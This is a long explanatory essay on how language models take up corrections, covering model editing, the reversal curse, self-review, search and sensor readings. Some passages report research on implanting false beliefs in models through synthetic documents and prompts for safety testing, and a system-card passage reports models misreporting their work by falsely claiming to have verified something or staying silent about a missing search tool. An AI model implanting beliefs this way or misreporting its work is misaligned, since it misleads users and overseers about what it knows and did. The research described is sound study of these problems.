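Two reports about an earlier model, Gemini 2.5, show more about whether a model acts on a correction. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a post on Google's developer forum, the model had attributed dates in 2025 to a wrong clock on the user's computer. When the user asked what day it thought it was, it apologised for "a complete error" but still wrote that 3 April 2025 was "only about a year from now". In *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, the model correctly gave the current date as 3 April 2025 but advised a user to rewrite events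 from January and March of that year as future possibilities, even though those months had passed.

### The fact or the word

Every objection so far has been about a fact, but people also write "that's wrong" when they use a word differently from the chatbot. Suppose Alice tells a chatbot that she has eggs, butter and oat drink, and asks what she can cook. It replies that she has no milk for pancakes, and she writes "that's wrong". She may have forgotten to mention a carton of cow's milk, or she may count oat drink as milk.

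The model can estimate which is likelier. Say that one person in five uses "milk" for oat drink too, and that 90% of those people would object to the reply. Of the others, perhaps 10% have forgotten a carton and would object for that reason. The odds that Alice and the model differ over the word are then:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.1) = 2.25

That is a probability of about 69%, which is too uncertain to act on without asking. The question "Do you mean the oat drink?" would resolve the uncertainty. It is the most specific kind of repair in Dingemanse and colleagues' study, and the model can ask it without seeing the fridge.

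The experiments on challenged answers reveal little about whether models do this. In a multiple-choice test, a user who prefers another option isn't using a word differently, and Tang and colleagues wrote their simulated user to be mistaken about the facts. A model that treats every objection as a dispute about facts would do well on such tests. With Alice, it would either insist that she had no milk or apologise and say that she did, without finding out what she meant.

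Research on common ground, what two speakers have established that they both understand, comes closer to the question. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) classifies what people and models do to maintain it, with labels such as "clarify", "repair", "reformulate" and "follow-up". ("Grounding" here means building this shared understanding, not connecting words to things.) Its benchmark has 1,740 tasks in four groups of nearly equal size, including one that calls for disambiguation and one that needs no grounding. A fair test needs both, because a chatbot that questioned every request would soon annoy users.

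Even recognising a request for clarification can be difficult. The researchers used a small language model to apply their labels and checked it on 30 conversations. On a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, it averaged 0.75 across all the labels and reached 0.67 for clarification, which had only seven examples in the sample. These labels can show whether a reply contained a request for clarification, but not whether the model correctly identified a word as the source of the trouble. Testing that would require pairs of conversations in which the same objection has different causes, such as a forgotten carton in one and a wider use of "milk" in the other.

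If Alice confirms that she means the oat drink, then she was right about her fridge, and the model was also right in its own sense of "milk". The model should then use "milk" in her sense for the rest of the conversation and suggest the pancakes. It should still warn her if a guest who is allergic to oats is coming to breakfast.

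## Making a correction spread and last

Alice's friend Priya has just moved from Manchester to Leeds. When Alice hears this, she also changes her mind about Priya's commute, because Priya works in Manchester and the train takes about an hour. A week later, Bob needs somewhere to stay in Leeds, and Alice thinks of Priya. The change in Alice's beliefs spread to the commute without anyone explaining it and lasted without a reminder, as uptake requires.

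A language model that has been corrected about where Priya lives can answer "Leeds" when asked directly, yet fail to apply the correction to related questions or to retain it. How well it does these things depends a good deal on where the system stores the correction.

### Context, notes and weights

If Alice tells a chatbot about the move, the model can combine her message with what it learned in training, for example to suggest a train to Manchester, but only until the conversation ends.

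The software around the model can make the correction last by saving a note, "Priya lives in Leeds", and pasting it into later conversations. The note helps only Alice, and only when the software loads it. Changing the weights affects everyone's conversations with that model, so it is a better way to correct a mistake about Burundi than one about Priya's address.

A note may also conflict with what the model learned in training. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, placed false statements before conversations with Qwen3-8B, a small text-only model. When the model went along with a statement, it nearly always mentioned where it came from. The researchers wanted a model for safety tests that would treat any supplied fact as its own knowledge, so they trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of invented facts, each document preceded by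 its fact. On simple questions about new facts, the share of answers that used the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86%.

Even after this training, the model abandoned the supplied facts more often than models that had learned the same facts through their weights when a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed. Because the facts were false, abandoning them brought the model closer to the truth, but a user might argue it out of a true note just as easily. Citing the note is often an advantage in a corrected chatbot, though the researchers counted it as a failure. If the chatbot answers "You told me last week that Priya had moved to Leeds", Alice can see where the answer came from and update the note when Priya moves again.

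### Editing a single fact

Model editing changes chosen weights so that a model gives a different answer about one fact. The best-known early method is ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. In one of their examples, an edit changes the location of the Space Needle, a tower, from Seattle to Paris in the model's answers.

They first looked for the part of the model that supplies "Seattle". They ran the model normally on a sentence about the tower and recorded its internal states. Then they added random noise to the numbers representing "The Space Needle" to obscure the subject. Finally, they reran the noisy version once for each internal state, restoring only that state to its original value. If restoring a state makes the model answer "Seattle" again, that state probably carries the information.

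In GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 factual statements. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of the recovery came from the part of each layer that processes each token separately, and little came from attention.

ROME treats that part of a layer as a store of keys and values. The key is a list of numbers that the model produces when it reaches the end of "The Space Needle". A table of weights, W, turns the key into another list, the value, which carries information about the tower to later layers. To find a new value, the researchers search for one that makes "Paris" the likely answer while changing as little as possible about what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a". They then change W so that the old key yields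 the new value. For any key k, the effect is:

new value for k = old value for k + s × (new value for the tower − old value for the tower)

s measures how much k overlaps with the tower's key, after allowing for how keys vary in ordinary text. For the tower, s is 1, so the new value replaces the old one exactly. A key with no overlap has an s of 0 and keeps its value. If another landmark had an s of 0.1, its value would move by a tenth of the change made for the tower, which might or might not affect the model's answers about that landmark.

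Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL. The new answer became more probable than the old one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the question. For related subjects that should have stayed the same, the right answer was the more probable one 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edits. Ordinary further training on the new sentence lowered it to 40.4%.

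The edited model also added claims that fit the new fact. After the researchers changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, it wrote that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit therefore changed more than one word, but the model made up the details, whereas Alice's conclusion about the commute at least draws on other things she knows about Priya.

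### Following the consequences

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, checked what else changes after an edit. They collected about 5,000 edits and devised six kinds of test, which would look like this for Priya:

| What the test covers | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Priya lives in West Yorkshire, because Leeds is there |
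| Facts about the new answer | The river in her home city is the Aire |
| Facts that lead to the subject | Bob's dentist is Priya, so his dentist lives in Leeds |
| Other names for the subject | Dr Sharma, who is Priya, lives in Leeds |
| Other items in a list | Adding a new hobby leaves her old ones in place |
| Properties the edit shouldn't affect | Her birthday stays the same |

The evaluation included only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. ROME and two similar methods still averaged between 38% and 66%. The methods did well with other names for the same subject but much worse with logical consequences and with questions that combined two facts.

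Writing the new fact in front of the question, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than changing the weights. On randomly chosen facts in LLaMA, a text-only model from Meta, this method averaged 82.5%, while ROME, which changes the weights, averaged 48.7%. The comparison favours putting the fact in the prompt, because the fact was right next to the question. In a real conversation, the correction may be many pages back.

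When ROME failed in LLaMA, the model gave its old answer in only about a fifth of the cases the researchers examined. In 45%, it declined to answer, using phrases such as "a mystery". In the rest, it gave a new error or irrelevant text. So a failed correction often damages related knowledge.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) later explained part of the trouble with combining facts. Shi trained three small text-only models on new facts, such as that a person is now a citizen of Japan. The models repeated the new facts 97% to 100% of the time. But when Shi asked for the head of state of the person's country, and didn't let the models write out steps first, they answered only about 30% of such questions correctly. They answered 51% to 54% correctly when the facts came from their original training.

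To work out such an answer, these models need a representation of Japan in their middle layers, where they look up facts about the country. Training on the new sentence mostly changes later layers, which help produce the word "Japan", so the model can name the new country but still look up facts about the old one. Shi tested this by replacing only the internal state for "the country she is a citizen of" with the original model's state when it reads about Japan. In one of the models, this roughly doubled the accuracy of every method that had done badly, to about 55%.

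Shi then trained the models to produce something close to that state on their own. The trained models answered between 62% and 71% of the two-step questions correctly, more than they did with their original knowledge. Earlier, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) had found in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* that ROME fails partly for a similar reason, because the new information can arrive too late for the next step. Making the same edit in more than one place raised accuracy by at least 15.5 points, though it somewhat reduced precision and fluency.

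The new training methods haven't stopped corrections from spreading too far. After ordinary training on a new fact, one of Shi's models correctly answered only 42% of the questions about the same property of other subjects that it had answered correctly before. Shi's method raised this to 66%, but that is still as if Alice, on hearing that Priya had moved to Leeds, became confused about where a third of her other friends lived.

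Writing out their reasoning could also have helped these models. Once a model has written "She is a citizen of Japan", the fact is in its context and the model can use it in the next step. This doesn't help when the question gives the model no reason to recall the fact, as when Bob asks Alice about Leeds without mentioning Priya.

### From Leeds back to Priya

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that a model trained on a fact in one order can fail to recall it in the other. They trained GPT-3, a text-only model, on invented facts that put the description first, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 rewordings of each. The model gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. After training on sentences that put the name first, the right name was no more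 probable than a random one when they gave the model the description.

Adding more rewordings, trying other models and showing other facts in both orders didn't help. The models could easily reverse the sentence when it was in the context, so they could draw the inference, but training on the sentence hadn't enabled them to recall the fact in both directions.

The researchers found a similar pattern for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son when given her name. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training text, and GPT-4 may have been declining to answer questions about private individuals.

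A person might also struggle to name a celebrity when given only the name of an obscure parent. Alice's recall isn't perfectly symmetrical either, and she may need a moment to think of Priya. But after learning who composed a piece of music, she would ordinarily do better than chance at naming the piece when given the composer.

*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because many facts appear too rarely. Training models on text in both directions, with names kept intact, made them much better at reversals. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a different mix of training data to raise a small model's success from near zero to 50%. They also proved that even a one-layer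 model can learn to reverse facts, so the failure isn't inherent in predicting one token after another.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked at what such fixes change inside a model. With standard training, the 4-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 still scored close to zero on reversals. When the researchers hid some of the words and trained it to restore them, it answered 45% of reversed questions about invented celebrities correctly. Accuracy fell back to zero unless the hidden words sometimes included the name that the reversed question asked for.

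By the measures the researchers used, a fact and its reverse were no more closely connected inside the model than two unrelated facts. They conclude that the model probably stores the two directions separately. If so, correcting one could leave the other wrong. Meng and colleagues had already warned that ROME needs two edits to change a fact in both directions.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that not every sentence has a useful reverse. "Burundi is south of Rwanda" can be reversed to "Rwanda is north of Burundi", but "Priya lives in Leeds" doesn't make "Priya" the right answer to "Who lives in Leeds?", because that question has hundreds of thousands of right answers. Priya is a good answer for Bob because he wants someone who might let him stay.

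### How firmly models hold implanted facts

A correction might spread to all the relevant questions and still disappear as soon as someone disputes it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) therefore tested three ways of giving a model a false fact. The first was a persuasive text placed before the conversation. The second was AlphaEdit, a later editing method that changes selected weights directly. The third was training on about 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, which a language model had written as though the fact were true. Most of the tests used Llama 3.3 70B, a large text-only model.

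One of the 24 false facts was that people should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tested how far this spread by asking the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They tested how well it lasted by telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, and by having another model argue against the false fact for four turns.

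| Method | Used the fact in related tasks | Kept it when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Text before the conversation | Mostly | Often gave it up |
| AlphaEdit | Mostly not | Mostly not |
| Training on documents | Mostly | Mostly, except for the most implausible facts |

Longer reasoning made little difference to whether models kept the facts they had learned from the documents. Qwen3-32B's reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but its answer was still 450°F. However, a model that had learned from documents that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Its answers depended on the task, much as a pupil might give the textbook answer in an exam without accepting it elsewhere.

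Slocum and colleagues also trained probes, like the one in the Othello experiment, to tell true statements from false ones. The probes mostly classified facts from the documents and the persuasive text as true. A stricter probe, trained partly on implanted facts, still identified most of the false ones, missing only the more plausible ones, all about recent events.

However, probes are hard to interpret. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested 16 models and found that common probes don't reliably detect whether a model treats a statement as true. A probe that can only output "true" or "false" has no suitable label for a claim about a town the model has never read about. The behavioural tests therefore seem to be better evidence that training on documents can make a fact spread and last.

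Resistance to challenge is a drawback when what the model has learned is false. In the debates about baking, the other model was right, and the trained model tried to persuade it otherwise. Alice wouldn't want her own chatbot to learn a mistake this firmly. A correction should survive a bare "are you sure?" but give way to good evidence. These tests mainly measured how well a falsehood survived.

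### False facts work too

Most of this research used falsehoods on purpose, because they make it easy to tell whether an edit has worked. If a model starts placing the Space Needle in Paris, it can't have learned that from its original training. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) notes that every new answer is false in the set of edits that Meng and colleagues built. The same method could also put the tower back in Seattle, because it changes the answer to whatever the editor supplies. Its success therefore doesn't show that the model is sensitive to where the tower is.

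Training on documents does work better for plausible claims. It worked worst for those that clashed with basic science and history, presumably because so much of the model's earlier training data contradicted them. But a model can find a false claim more plausible than the true one. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising events from after the model's training data ended, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and wrote false versions in which they hadn't happened. Even before any editing, the model often favoured the false versions. A model can therefore resist a surprising true correction as it would a falsehood, as Karpathy found when he told Gemini 3 the date.

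How well an editing method introduces errors may also be a poor guide to how well it removes them. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, cite earlier evidence that giving a model a false belief is easier than correcting one. They recommend testing editing methods on mistakes that models actually make, though these are getting harder to collect as models improve.

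Forged documents can also give people false beliefs. If Alice received a convincing letter saying that Priya had moved, she would change her mind about the commute even if Priya hadn't moved, so she could take up the correction fully and still be wrong.

### What else should change

Judging whether an edit spread correctly requires knowing what should have changed, and Hase and colleagues argue that this is often unclear. Someone who learns from a reliable source that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian or both are something else. Quine's point that experience doesn't determine which beliefs to revise applies here, and philosophers have no agreed way to rank the possibilities.

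Priya's commute is a more ordinary case. She may have kept her job in Manchester or found one in Leeds, so the probability that she now has a long commute is:

P(long commute) = P(kept job) × P(long commute | kept job) + P(new job) × P(long commute | new job)

Suppose Alice and Bob learn that Priya has moved, and each estimates the chance that she now has a long commute. Alice thinks there is a 60% chance that Priya kept her job. If she did, the chance of a long commute is 70%, since she might work from home, and if she didn't, it is 5%. Alice's estimate is therefore 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 44%. Bob knows that Priya was fed up with her boss, so he puts the chance that she kept her job at 20%, which gives 18%. Both have responded sensibly to the same news, so there is no single right estimate. To mark a model's answer, a researcher would first have to find out what else the model assumes.

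Hase and colleagues avoided this problem by building a small artificial world in which they knew all the probabilities. They trained a model from scratch on sentences about people's schools, jobs and so on, and used Bayes' rule to calculate how each edit should affect related facts. In one case, changing where a woman had studied should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new school but not the new occupation. On related questions whose most likely answer should have changed, its accuracy fell from 97% before the edit to 1% after. This was a very small model, and a larger one might do better, but the failure wasn't caused by uncertainty about the right answers.

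In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that a base model isn't at fault when its answers contradict each other. Its task is to match text that contains contradictions, so doing the task well means contradicting itself. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, so their beliefs ought to be consistent. Hofweber and colleagues think a model's should be too once post-training has given its internal states the aim of being true. Their argument is close to Coelho Mollo and Millière's.

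They also propose a way to measure how strongly a model holds a claim, by comparing the probabilities of its agreeing and disagreeing:

strength of belief = P(agrees) / [P(agrees) + P(disagrees)]

If a model is asked whether Priya lives in Leeds and gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" a probability of 0.20, the strength is 0.75. When the same model is asked whether she lives somewhere other than Leeds, the strength should be 0.25. This check can expose an edit that changed one answer but not its opposite, and it doesn't require anyone to decide what Priya did about her job.

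Cohen and colleagues counted "unknown" as a failure. That was fair for questions whose answers followed from the edit, but "unknown" may be the best answer about Priya's commute until somebody knows more. Hase and colleagues point out that an edit is usually a single sentence, with no source and no conversation around it, whereas Alice heard about the move from Priya and can ask her whether she has changed jobs.

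## Giving the model something to check against

If Alice wants to know whether Priya has changed jobs, she has to ask, because thinking harder won't tell her. Many of a chatbot's mistakes also take outside information to find. The software around the model may let it search the web, run a program or read a sensor before it answers, and any of these can show that its draft answer is wrong. To measure how much they help, we first need to know how well a model does when it can only reread its own answer.

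### Rereading an answer

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models a question, told them to review their answer for problems, and then put the question again with the review in the context. Nobody told the models whether they had been right. They mostly got worse:

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Reviews guided by an answer key |
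|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test, so its smaller changes could be chance. The last column shows the results when the answer key is used to end the review as soon as the model is right. Several earlier studies did this, which is why they found that self-review worked. It sets the share of right answers spoiled to zero in Lee's formula for the effect of a challenge, so accuracy can't fall. Even guessing would raise it. The common-sense questions have five options each, so a model that started at 75.8% and then guessed up to twice among the options it hadn't tried would reach about 88%, only slightly below GPT-3.5's 89.7%.

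Letting copies of a model criticise one another didn't help much either. On the maths problems, three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds produced nine responses and reached 83.0%, while a majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%. Ryo Kamoi and colleagues surveyed this research in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024). They found no study in which models succeeded on general tasks using feedback they had been prompted to give themselves, but they found good results where reliable feedback came from outside.

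Models fail to correct themselves partly because they don't use abilities they have. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often miss mistakes in their own output that they would fix in someone else's. This blind spot averaged 64.5%, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) recounts that appending the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. "Wait" contains no information about the mistake, so the models must already have had what they needed to find it.

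Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer, often go back over their work without being prompted. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight such models did each time their working reached an answer, using five sets of maths problems. More than 90% of the time, the model went on to confirm the answer it had. In most cases, fewer than 2% of these second looks turned a wrong answer into a right one. They took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The count leaves out any mistake a model caught before reaching an answer, so it may understate how often models correct themselves.

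Whether rereading helps depends a lot on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles called SAT problems. A tiny example is to decide whether A, B and C are true or false so that "A or B", "not A, or C", and "not B, or not C" all hold. One solution is to make A and C true and B false. Large puzzles are hard to solve, but anyone can check a proposed solution one condition at a time. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning.

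| Model | Puzzles, before and after review | Right answers spoiled | Expert questions, before and after review | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 0.0% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 0.4% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 0.4% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 8.5% |
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 2.1% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 6.0% |

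Claude Haiku 4.5 first answered 11% of the expert questions correctly, then changed more than three quarters of those answers to wrong ones while correcting some it had missed. That looks more like answering again from scratch than checking. On the puzzles, it didn't change any correct answers to wrong ones. Everything it needed to check its answer was in the question, as with the arithmetic that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalculated.

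### Looking it up

The question about Rwanda's southern neighbour doesn't contain the information needed to settle the answer, so outside information should help more. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, tested a self-correction method called Reflexion with and without outside tools. On a test whose questions require combining several facts, the models' average accuracy was 80.8% before correction, 69.5% after Reflexion without tools, and 88.0% after Reflexion with them. This comparison somewhat overstates the tools' benefit, because Reflexion's inventors designed it to use them, and another method reached 85.5% without any.

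Braintrust's *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026) reports that adding search raised the accuracy of four current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, by between 34.2 and 76.4 points. The questions seem to concern current events, which a model can't have learned about in training, so nobody should expect gains this large for Burundi. The choice of model also mattered much less once they could all search in the same way, with the gap between the best and worst falling from 47.9 points to 5.6.

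Search also helps with facts that models could have learned in training, but less. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how often several models made factual errors in three tests. On the hardest test, the lowest error rate was 3.7% with browsing off and 1.0% with it on.

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, compared 15 models on questions to answer from memory and on others to answer with a search tool:

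| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% |

These columns suggest that a model with rather little stored knowledge can still answer well when it can look things up. They don't measure the effect of search, because the questions differ, and the researchers picked the memory questions partly because they were hard for open models.

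Finding a document doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. In another part of the same benchmark, models had to write long answers based only on a document they were given, and the best score was 74.2%. A system may also fail to search without telling anyone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that gives models tasks that would normally need search, but makes the search tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also chose coding tasks to tempt models into dishonesty, such as falsely reporting that they had verified something. Sol misreported its work on these tasks four times as often as Astra. A record of the search is better evidence that a chatbot checked the map than its own statement that it did.

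### A message, a receipt and a sensor

Search can answer the question about Burundi but not the one about Alice's fridge, because no web page lists what is in it. In *Sailing by the Stars*, Wu (2025) sorts the feedback that models can learn from by source: people, the model itself, another model, fixed rules, a store of knowledge such as Wikipedia, or a tool such as a compiler. During use, a text-only model receives all feedback as text, and what that text can correct depends on how it was produced.

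Suppose Bob reads in a chatbot's reply that there's milk at home. Alice then types "There's no milk." Her message reflects what's in the fridge only if she looked, and it also depends on what she counts as milk. If the model is uncertain, its reply can include questions about whether she checked behind the juice or whether there's any oat drink. She can then look again, so a message from a person can lead to checks that the person hadn't thought of.

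A receipt might instead read "whole milk, 2 litres, Monday, 18:04". This is good evidence that somebody bought milk on Monday, and it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But the text didn't change as Bob used the milk on his cereal all week. The model can infer from the receipt and the household's habits that the milk has probably run out, and it can compare the receipt with other documents, but it can't get information from the receipt about what has happened since.

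Suppose the fridge has a shelf that weighs whatever stands on a marked spot, and software turns the weight into a line of text, "milk: 0 ml". The line appears without anyone looking in the fridge or believing anything, and it changes when the amount of milk does. In this respect it isn't testimony. People still decided what the shelf would measure, though. If Alice puts oat drink on the spot, the reading will be "milk: 500 ml", which is open to the same disagreement she and Bob had over the word "milk".

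Much less can go wrong with a program's error message than with a sensor reading. If the model writes a program to scale up a pancake recipe and the computer reports a division by zero on line 12, running the program has produced evidence that it doesn't work. No one had to attach a sensor or decide what counts as milk. The program is also text, so the model can inspect the code that failed. But a program can run without errors and still give the wrong amount of flour, so the model needs a separate check of whether the recipe is right.

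The wording of a line doesn't show where it came from. Bob could type "milk: 0 ml" himself, and an app that estimates the milk from old receipts could print the same tokens. The software therefore has to label the line's source, and the model has to rely on that label.

Even a real reading isn't conclusive. Suppose that the model gives a 70% chance that there's milk. When there is none, the sensor reads zero 98% of the time. When there is some, it reads zero 4% of the time, because somebody has put the carton in the door. After a reading of zero, the odds that there's no milk are:

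(0.30 / 0.70) × (0.98 / 0.04) = 10.5

That is a probability of about 91%. If there is also a 5% chance that the sensor is stuck on zero, the figure drops to about 83%. Repeating the reading won't help, since a stuck sensor will give the same result. A log that shows 600 ml on Tuesday, 250 ml on Wednesday and 0 ml now is much more useful, because a sensor stuck all week couldn't have produced it. A text-only model can make this check by itself.

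### Whether a reading counts as looking

Even the narrower version of Shanahan's premise, that the model has access to the fridge only through what people write about it, doesn't cover a sensor reading, because nobody writes the reading. The premise would have to be weakened again to say that the model has access to the fridge only through text, and that someone else has to arrange for that text to depend on the fridge.

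The model's position then resembles a scientist's. A physicist has never seen a quark and works from numbers on a screen, usually produced by equipment that other people built. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly point out that people learn about quarks and ancient cities through testimony, diagrams, instruments and books. A reading can also contradict everything the model has written so far, much as Robinson was surprised when his stone bounced off the frozen pond. The model has access if access means receiving something that would have been different had the fridge been different.

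A scientist, however, can also open the instrument and find a loose wire. Alice can put an unopened litre of milk on the shelf and see whether the reading goes up to 1,000 ml. She can tell that the carton is full by lifting it, so she is checking the sensor against her own experience, as the blind man used his feet to check what his friend told him about steps. The model could generate a request for this test, but it would receive only her message and another reading.

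The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. An astronomer may work for years with data from a telescope she has never visited, trusting the engineers who maintain it. People also can't check their senses without using their senses, so they compare one with another, as when they feel a stick that looks bent in water. A model with a weighing shelf and a separate detector for the smell of milk could compare their readings in the same way, as long as the two instruments don't share a fault. If software let the model turn off the fridge's cooling, it could also test the thermometer by checking whether the temperature reading rises.

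So a reading does give a model access to the fact it measures. But the model can't check the whole arrangement without depending on other people having set it up properly. This matters little for the milk, because Alice can inspect the shelf. It would matter more if everyone relied on the model and nobody looked in the fridge any more.

### The model and the system around it

Shanahan would say that the fridge sensor changes nothing about the model. He considers a system that regularly consults Wikipedia and edits the model's weights to keep its facts up to date. The model inside it, he writes, is still a sequence predictor and has no more access to the world than before. It makes better sense to say that the whole system, rather than the model, has beliefs that change with the evidence. Even then he urges caution, because when Alice looks up Burundi, she changes as "a language-using animal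 inhabiting a shared world" with others.

A natural reply is that we judge people as wholes too. The parts of Bob's brain that produce speech get information about the fridge only through signals from his eyes, but we still say that Bob has looked. If a chatbot with a sensor gives the right answer because of the reading, it seems fair to credit the whole system with checking, whatever we think of the model on its own.

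Shanahan can accept most of this, since he doesn't think it is confused to say that a whole system has beliefs. His remaining reasons concern what people share, including an evolutionary history and the expectations that go with it. These reasons count much more strongly against assuming that a chatbot believes things as Alice does than against saying that it checked.

Bob can see wherever he goes, but the same model may run with a sensor in Alice's kitchen and without one on Bob's phone. This difference affects correction because what the model can find out depends on settings that someone else controls, as Karpathy discovered when he turned on Gemini 3's search tool.

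Coelho Mollo and Millière ask which part of such a system has states that are about the world. It could be the base model, a part that plans, or the whole running loop of model and tools. They leave the question open, but anyone correcting the system faces a practical version of it, which is to find the part that caused the error. Suppose the system reports milk and Bob finds none. A jar of pickles may be standing on the weighing spot, the software may have pasted in yesterday's reading, or the model may have written "there's milk" even though its context contained "0 ml". Changing the model's weights would help only in the last case. In the others, it could do harm by teaching the model to discount a sensor that usually works.

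### What pictures add

Shanahan doubts that a photograph of the open fridge would remove most of these difficulties. He notes that when a model that takes images says a picture shows a dog, its words may depend on something that tends to appear with dogs, such as a kennel. It would then also report a dog when there was only a kennel. Similarly, a model might report milk because there is a white carton next to the butter.

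In 2025, An Vo and colleagues showed vision models pictures altered to contradict what the models had learned. The models answered from what they had learned, as if someone had looked at a picture of a five-legged dog and counted four legs. A model that does this receives the evidence but doesn't use it, so showing it the empty shelf might not correct it.

Models also scored low on questions about pictures in late 2025. Cheng and colleagues tested models on about 1,500 such questions, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 46.9% acceptably. An acceptable answer had to include the essential facts and contain no contradictions, so a model could fail for reasons other than misreading the picture. One response correctly identified an old Mexican locomotive but gave the wrong year for its introduction, which isn't visible in the photograph. Another response clearly misread the picture. It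 described a mural's letters and their colours correctly, but said the artist's signature was in white inside the painting, when it was in black below it.

These results show that having a picture isn't enough, but pictures may still affect a model's words. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, studied how such an effect develops. They trained small models on transcripts of adults and children talking, which included notes about the scene, such as "takes book from mother". They gave each word two unrelated code numbers, one for the notes and one for speech, so at the start of training "book" in a note was no more closely linked to a spoken "book" than to a spoken "train".

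They then measured how much a matching scene helped a model to predict the spoken word:

gain = average of ln [P("book" | scene with a book) / P("book" | scene with something else)]

If a model gives "book" a probability of 0.20 after a scene with a book and 0.05 after a scene with a toy, the gain is ln 4, or about 1.39. The gain grew steadily during training in transformers, the usual design for language models. Early in training, it was larger for words that often appeared in both notes and speech. How often words appeared in both explained less and less of the gain as it continued to grow, so the models had learned more than which words occur together.

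The researchers traced the link to a handful of attention heads, small units that each move information between tokens. These heads, mostly in the middle layers, carried information from the book in the scene to the place where the model predicted the next spoken word. Switching them off in a 12-layer model raised the average negative logarithm of the right word's probability from 4.77 to 5.62. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability fell by more than half. Switching off the same number of other heads made no difference.

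When photographs replaced the notes, the same pattern appeared but was somewhat weaker. For the mismatched scenes, the researchers used software to paint over the object in the photograph. They again found heads that carried information from the part of the image showing the object, and predictions got worse when they turned these heads off.

This partly answers Shanahan's worry about the kennel. He calls the relation between a user's picture and a model's words "mere correlation", whereas the relation between the world and people's words is causal. He grants that the model's calculations have causes, but his concern is the link between words and the world. A photograph of a dog looks as it does because of the dog, so if the model's word depends on the part of the photograph that shows the dog, a causal chain runs from the dog to the word. The experiment shows that training can produce such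 a chain, though the altered pictures show that models don't always rely on it.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

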